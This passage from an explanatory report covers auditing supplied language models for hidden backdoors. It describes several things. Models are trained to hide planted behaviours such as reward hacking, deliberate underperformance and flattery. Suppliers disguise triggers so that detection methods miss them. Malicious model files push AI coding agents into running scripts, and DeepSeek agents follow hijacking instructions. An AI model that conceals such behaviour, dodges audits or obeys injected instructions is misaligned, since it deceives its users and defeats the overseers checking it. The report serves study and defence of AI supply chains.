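A trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase may be especially hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by users who are obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. The researchers had the model write freely 512 times, and only one result related to the backdoor, a question about a book title that would not have triggered it. They were testing only the idea that a model's trigger will appear in its output if it writes enough, not the scanner as a whole.

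### Auditing games and AuditBench

Some planted behaviour needs no secret phrase to trigger it. For example, a model may subtly favour one country's interests whenever policy comes up. Researchers have studied such cases with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour and another tries to discover it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

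Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer can't play again. AuditBench replaces the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigates 56 target models. The main targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The researchers trained the targets not to disclose the behaviour when asked about it. The auditor makes ten guesses after each investigation and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour.

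The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses another model to write many openings for pieces of text, has the target continue them, and gives the auditor all the results. The tool requires some control over how the target generates text, but no inspection of the target's internal activity.

Tools that used internal activity were less helpful. On the easiest group of targets, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training against confession, they made the auditor slightly worse. They helped on some individual targets. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, one internal tool raised the number of successes in 16 attempts from 1 to 8, but the best conversational tools reached 15.

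One of these internal tools alters the target's activity as it runs, to try to make it more honest. It reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on them. A model's report of its own faults under this tool is therefore poor evidence against its supplier.

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected detection as much as the choice of tool did. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in models that had learned them from documents about themselves and had the weaker training against confessing. In models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing a tool on only one type of model can give false confidence.

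AuditBench does not show how often the auditor would report planted behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have some. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, and a buyer would still have to work out which guess, if any, was correct.

Stronger auditors may do better. Bulut cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined models of 8 to 31 billion weights, with access to the weights and permission to run the models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with planted backdoors and only 1 of 103 public models that the researchers had left unaltered. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the backdoored models and 2 of the unaltered ones. However, GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unaltered models, so it cleared none of them.

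### When the supplier knows the test

The following table compares the conditions of the main experiments. Their success rates are not directly comparable because the experiments measured different things on different models.

| Experiment | What the auditor could use | Reference model | Model size (weights) | False alarms | Did the supplier adapt to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update review from weights | Weights, brief, example tasks | Trusted base and clean fine-tunes | 270 million; small check at 1 billion | 7 of 320 | No |
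| Update review from outputs | Running both models, brief, example tasks | Trusted base and clean fine-tunes | 270 million | 1 of 160 full fine-tunes; 1 of 48 adapters | No |
| Reading triggers from weights | Weights only | Trusted base and clean fine-tunes | Up to about 500 million | 0 of 6 after correction; 2 of 6 before | Yes, and the method failed |
| LoRA as Oracle | Weights, further training, clean images | None | Image classifiers, about 8 to 87 million | 12 of 48 | Yes, with mixed results |
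| Microsoft's scanner | Model files, running the model | None required | 270 million to 14 billion | 0 of 13 | Microsoft describes no such test |
| AuditBench | Conversation, control of text generation, internal activity | None for the best tool | Mainly 70 billion | No clean models among the 56 | Partly: targets trained not to confess |

The last column matters most if the supplier may be dishonest. Bulut states that his results don't cover a supplier who knows the method. He also raises a risk that nobody has tested. The supplier controls the weights from which the script computes the page, and might be able to use them to influence the language model that reads it.

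Arazzi and Nocera trained backdoored models to evade their measurement. They could not produce a backdoor that was both invisible and impossible to remove, but detection did get worse, and one kind of backdoor kept reappearing and disappearing during the repair. Some backdoors also evaded the method without being trained to do so. In one type, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, and the method did not rank the target class first for any of the four models tested.

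A check of a model's internal workings can fail when the supplier controls the weights, even if the model's visible behaviour has not changed.

Khilar provides the clearest measurements of this. The method still identified the trigger in most models after several attempts at disguise, but two strategies defeated it. One hid the trigger in all 16 models tested. The other hid it in all eight models tested, while the backdoors still worked perfectly and the models' ordinary accuracy did not change. The weights of those eight models still contained some evidence of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first. An auditor who checked the top ten candidates instead of only the first would have found the trigger in all eight. Khilar does not offer this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause.

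## Known incidents and official checks of supplied models

Researchers planted every backdoor in those experiments. As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of real users receiving a language model whose weights a supplier or intruder had deliberately backdoored. In July, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) similarly found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

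The nearest thing to an exception was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. In 2023 it edited the open model GPT-J to state a false fact, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from its real publisher's. Mithril announced this itself, as a warning.

Model downloads have exposed people to harm in other ways. Attackers have put malicious programs in model files. Some popular models also write less secure code for certain customers, though the reasons are disputed.

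### Malicious programs in model files

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories there, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Each attack used material stored alongside the weights in the model file, not the weights themselves. Two of the files contained a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. The other three were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a script.

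Most of those 2,428 downloads probably should not be counted as victims. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), 1,946 of them were of the two models with the Windows program, which the publisher activated only through an update on 26 November, the day before Düzgün's article appeared. Earlier copies contained the program but nothing to start it. A careful scan in early November could therefore have found it, whereas Swaprum's malicious code was not in the contract before the upgrade. Hugging Face had blocked all five models by 29 November (Dobler, 2026, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*).

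Some fake model repositories contain no model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that counterfeit copies of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network. In November the security firm JFrog found a supposed version of Meta's Llama whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the program, which ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload. That day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

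An auditor who studied only the weights could have approved all five of Düzgün's models, and the emptiest fakes had no weights to study. These attacks resemble StableMagnet's library more than a backdoor in a model. The malicious parts are ordinary programs, so ordinary security scanners can look for them. The same scan did not cover backdoors in weights, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the other three million repositories have them.

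### Code that gets worse for some customers

In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on a downloaded copy of the model, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the instructions, most of which included an irrelevant description of a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated the security of the answers, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a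 person also rated.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the instructions did not describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Each version of the instructions was run with 250 prompts, so the difference is about 20 answers. CrowdStrike reports that several such differences were statistically significant but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. With 121 versions, a few large differences would appear by chance. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the work in detail in its written reasoning.

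CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association then affected its code. The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate. A saboteur would gain little from flaws in an extra eight answers out of a hundred, which fits an accident, but one worried about discovery might prefer a small effect.

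Two later studies found similar patterns in other models. In May 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), says that the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the code was for a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, the fourth did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Only 1,016 of 3,389 runs produced a vulnerability score, according to the technical appendix. That is about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and customers, so some of these percentages are probably based on few answers.

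Booz Allen says that the models did not generate backdoors and that it has no proof the flaws were deliberate. One exchange in the appendix suggests a more ordinary explanation for some of the bad code. When asked for air-defence software, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cited a general rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the software anyway, with more bugs than usual. Booz Allen still recommends banning the Chinese models from government use, and it advertises its ability to evaluate such models.

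The most careful measurement comes from Hirundo, a company that modifies open models to change their behaviour. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had a smaller version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each customer, changing only the phrase identifying the customer. Hirundo then attacked the services with ready-made exploits, which is a firmer test than having another model rate the code. According to the independent summary *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), at least one attack succeeded against 70% of the services built for a US defence contractor and 59% of those built for a Chinese one. Nearly half of those built for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral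 customer. Hirundo had picked this task because it showed the clearest gap among 11 tried on a small scale, so the gap on other tasks is probably smaller. The summary reported no known outside replication as of 1 November.

Luria presents the study as proof that the weakness is in the weights. That adds little, because when someone runs a model on their own computer and changes only the customer's name, any consistent difference in the code has to come from the weights. After Hirundo retrained the model to remove its political slant, the three main gaps were no longer significant, which supports CrowdStrike's idea of a side effect, though a gap for the US contractor remained in another comparison. Neither result shows whether anyone intended the gap, and Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot determine this. Luria still calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early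 evidence of backdoors", but neither company's findings support that description.

These models behave differently under particular conditions, as a model with a backdoor would, but there is no evidence that somebody planted the difference. Political training alone is not such evidence, because suppliers elsewhere also shape their models' opinions. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's findings under a headline that accused both DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok of toeing the party line. Semgrep notes that what one user considers model poisoning, another may consider an alignment problem.

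### What the government evaluations tested

The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek mainly covered dangers other than hidden malicious logic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied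 with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

A buyer has good reason to care especially about the hijacking result, but it measures what a third party can make the model do. It doesn't show whether the supplier weakened the model on purpose, because skimping on safety training would produce the same numbers. The announcement was also partly advocacy. In it, the Secretary of Commerce says the findings show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

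CAISI has since evaluated several other Chinese models. Its November 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking was about capability, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was about capability and cost. Its later assessment of Kimi K3 includes tests of the model's ability to exploit software flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covered security in more depth. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model were more effective, though GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). These results make it seem less likely that Chinese suppliers build in the weakness found in DeepSeek in 2025 as a matter of policy.

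CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It therefore had what a weight-level audit needs, but it used the weights only to run the model. The tests it lists all give the model tasks and score its outputs, and none searches for an unknown trigger. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

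### Why a backdoor could go unnoticed

The thefts at Merlin and Swaprum became public because the money moved on a public ledger, where anyone could see when the pools emptied, which account took the assets and what code was running. Investigators worked backwards from each theft to the lines of code that allowed it.

Nothing comparable exists for models. Suppose a model writes a faulty login page and someone breaks in six months later. No public record connects the page with the weights that produced it, and the company will probably blame an ordinary programming error. It will usually be right, given that nearly a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable even when the instructions contained no sensitive words. A backdoor aimed at one customer might leave no trace elsewhere, and no backdoor leaves a trace until someone uses its trigger.

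The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none, and no evidence that there are many. Attackers may have little reason to alter weights while people will download and run an ordinary malicious program with "Qwen2" in its name.

A suspected case may also be harder to confirm in model weights than in contracts. Contract developers usually revealed their intent by taking the money and deleting their websites. Those cases suggest that a finding about weights would probably need outside evidence too, such as training records, an insider's account, or a trigger and response too specific to be explained as an accident.

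### What hashes, signatures and lineage records establish

Buyers can at least check which model they have received. They can compare hashes, as with contract code, and look for a digital signature, which the publisher makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A lineage record lists the models, data and training behind the weights.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
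|---|---|---|
| File hash | This copy is identical to a particular published copy | Who trained the model, how, and what it does |
| Signature | Whoever holds a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the holder is honest, or is the rightful owner of the key |
| Lineage record | What the supplier says went into the model | Whether the record is true and complete, and what earlier models passed on |

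A signature from Alibaba would have let users who checked for it tell real copies of Qwen2 from the fakes. Signatures would not have helped with the five models that Düzgün found, because their publisher could have signed its own malicious files. Hashes recorded before 26 November would have shown that two of those files had changed, but the earlier versions already contained the dormant program. Hashes also stop being useful when someone converts a model to a more compact format. The conversion rounds the weights, so even an honest copy no longer matches the original, and the user has to trust whoever converted it.

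Lineage is the hardest of the three to establish. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Luria notes that the coding model in Cursor, a popular American programming tool, is built on the Chinese model Kimi. Thomson Reuters' in-house model descends from Qwen. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that research by Cisco, the network equipment company, found that country-of-origin labels can obscure a model's ancestry and inherited behaviour.

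Even a truthful record of the base model can mislead. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, an American model, on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The smaller model showed much the same bias as DeepSeek-R1, often in a more extreme form. A record that named only the source of the original weights would have listed an American model, although the behaviour came from a Chinese one. Semgrep compares the problem to a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. The compiler secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it compiled, and into later versions of itself, while its own source code looked clean.

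### What outside auditors would examine

Auditors with access to a supplier's records could check some of these claims. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for developers of advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The highest level would best suit an adaptive supplier, but it is the furthest from current practice. AVERI wants auditors to have secure access to non-public information and to examine a company's practices as well as its models. Such access could include the weights, but the levels are not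 defined by whether auditors search the weights for backdoors.

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before the standards exist. The announced terms do not specify an examination of model weights. The companies will hire their own auditors, as smart contract developers do. The agreement includes none of the Chinese suppliers whose models CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and CAISI tested.

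An audit of a finished model also leaves open what the supplier might do to it afterwards, and a US court has treated that possibility as a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by a 2–1 vote. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This continuing power resembles that of an owner who can upgrade a smart contract, which auditors report as a centralization risk.

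In August, a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation made under another law, holding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.
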